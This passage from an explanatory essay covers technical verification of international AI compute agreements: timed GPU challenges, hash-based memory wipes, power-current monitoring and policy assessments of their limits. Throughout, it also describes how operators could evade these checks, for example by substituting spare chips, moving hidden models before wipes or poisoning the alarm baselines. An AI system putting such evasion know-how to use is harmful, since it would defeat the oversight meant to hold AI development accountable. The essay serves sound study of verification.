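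An operator might have a different chip answer the challenge. Monfared and colleagues propose using rounding differences to identify the model of GPU that responded, but this can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. If challenges were rare, one spare chip could answer for many busy ones. Inspectors should therefore challenge many chips at once, so that the operator needs a spare for each busy one. Monfared and colleagues present all their measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs.

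### Wiping the memory

A memory wipe erases anything the operator has not declared. The operator overwrites the memory with numbers the inspector can check, which leaves no room for a hidden model. A secret training run then loses all its progress unless the operator has a copy outside, and bringing that copy back in would leave a trace at the boundary taps.

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a method and some early tests. The inspector could send enough random numbers to fill the memory, but even at 400 gigabits per second it would take two to three hours to send the 500 terabytes needed for one rack. In Amodo's method, the machine generates the numbers itself:

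1. The inspector sends a short random seed.
2. The machine uses the seed to calculate a long series of hashes and writes them into every available part of its memory.
3. The inspector asks for the hashes at randomly chosen locations and sets a short deadline for each answer.
4. The inspector checks the answers against its own calculations.

Each hash depends on several earlier ones:

*L*(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*<sub>k</sub>))

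Here *L*(*n*) is the number stored at location *n*, and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>k</sub> are the earlier steps it depends on. A machine that has stored *L*(*n*) can look it up immediately, but one that has deleted it to save space must first recalculate many of the earlier hashes.

The deadline must be too short for this recalculation. Amodo allowed one millisecond, in which the processor it tested could calculate 40,900 hashes. It then arranged the series so that recovering any stored hash would require calculating at least 65,536 hashes.

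This precaution makes wiping slow because most of the hashes the machine computes are intermediate steps that it does not keep. In one calculation, filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) required computing 9.1 trillion hashes to store 4.4 billion, which would take about 61 hours. Amodo shortened the process by dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel. From tests on H200 accelerators, it estimates that wiping a compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. These figures correct an earlier version of the post, which left out part of the security requirement.

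The 43 minutes cover only memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo's test disk had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that rate, wiping the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

Some memory has to be left unwiped because it holds the software that performs the wipe. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes. For larger systems, it expects less than one gibibyte to be left. A data center with 100,000 accelerators, four to a tray, would have about 25,000 trays. If every tray kept one gibibyte, the data center would retain about 27 terabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit in two terabytes. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the unwiped memory contained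 only the agreed software.

The operator must also wipe all connected machines at the same time. Otherwise it could move a secret model from one machine to another ahead of the wipe. Amodo points out that network switches also have memory, which it has not yet worked out how to erase.

A wipe limits how long a secret computation can continue, but it does not reveal what the chips did before it. If the operator had to wipe everything once a week, 5,000 hidden accelerators could perform only about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations before losing their work, compared with 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> over 90 days. A weekly wipe of 43 minutes would take up about 0.4% of the data center's time, but one that took 24 hours because of the disks would take up 14%. Even frequent wipes would do little against short jobs, such as using an existing model to plan a cyberattack.

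### Electricity as a further check

Electricity use can provide a separate check on the log. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power cable of one H200, recorded the current while the GPU did permitted work, and then looked for current that differed from those recordings. The method detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

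These results come from a single GPU running a small model. With a sensor on each of 100,000 accelerators, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour. The operator could also sabotage the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings made the method miss one kind of hidden training completely, and its response to permitted work did not reveal the problem.

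Converting electricity into an amount of computation is less precise. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid Computing's plan for its own project, sets a target error of at most 10%. If all the meters were wrong in the same direction, an error of that size could hide a gap twice as large as the 5% one in the running example.

### Four assessments

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides the verification of large-scale AI computing into four subgoals:

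- **1A:** Declared models and their outputs came from the computations the operator claims.
- **1B:** The declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
- **2A:** The operator has accounted for all use of known AI data centers.
- **2B:** Nobody has hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips that could be used for violations.

Lodged commitments and re-runs mainly serve subgoal 1A. Gaps and false records in the log are a problem for 2A, and undeclared chips for 2B. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually meet all four subgoals with six largely independent methods. Three use technology: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering.

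Human sources could reveal a hidden site that appears in no log, and states could start using these sources with relatively little preparation. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

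Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They describe their assumptions as pessimistic. One is that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to monitor small sites as well as large ones.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is difficult to verify that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Operators may find ways around many of the tests, and re-running declared work requires computers that both sides trust. But Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, and states could verify many agreements soon if they had enough political will.

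These assessments disagree partly about which data centers matter. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could be combined for a large training run. Harack and colleagues also want to cover small sites. The arithmetic above supports broader coverage, since 5,000 chips could exceed the example's training limit in a single inspection period.

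They also differ in how confident they are about the technology. The five-year forecast by Harack and colleagues depends on equipment that nobody has yet built and tested against a determined state. The experiments with memory wipes and timed challenges used a few machines at most, so they give the forecast only limited support.

In an August 2026 War on the Rocks essay comparing AI verification with the 1963 test-ban talks, Daley raises a different objection, that better verification may make an agreement harder to reach. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To show that a run had stayed below the threshold, a state might have to disclose how many chips it had, how it connected them and how heavily it used them. Its rival could then work out how quickly the state could mobilize its computing power and where the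 bottlenecks were.

Measures that make a log more complete also increase the risk of exposing confidential information, because they require records of idle time and repairs as well as of work. Commitments hide the individual records, but the inspector still needs an inventory and some totals. Daley warns that even a series of summary figures could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, particularly if a rival combines them with satellite images, hiring data and electricity use. The rival could also store the figures and analyze them later with better software.

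Limiting what inspectors learn leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter checks. Those checks would expose more secrets. As a remedy, Daley proposes *filterability*, in which the monitoring system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state verify what it has disclosed. Daley says that whether this is possible against a rival state remains "conjecture".

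Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and think states could verify computations on a very large scale while robustly protecting everyone's privacy and security. Sealed rooms and zero-knowledge proofs might achieve this for individual records, but the inspector would still learn how many chips there are and how much time is unexplained. Even if cryptographic proofs hid some of these totals, the parties would have to agree on limits for them. Daley treats the remaining uncertainty as a matter of political judgment.
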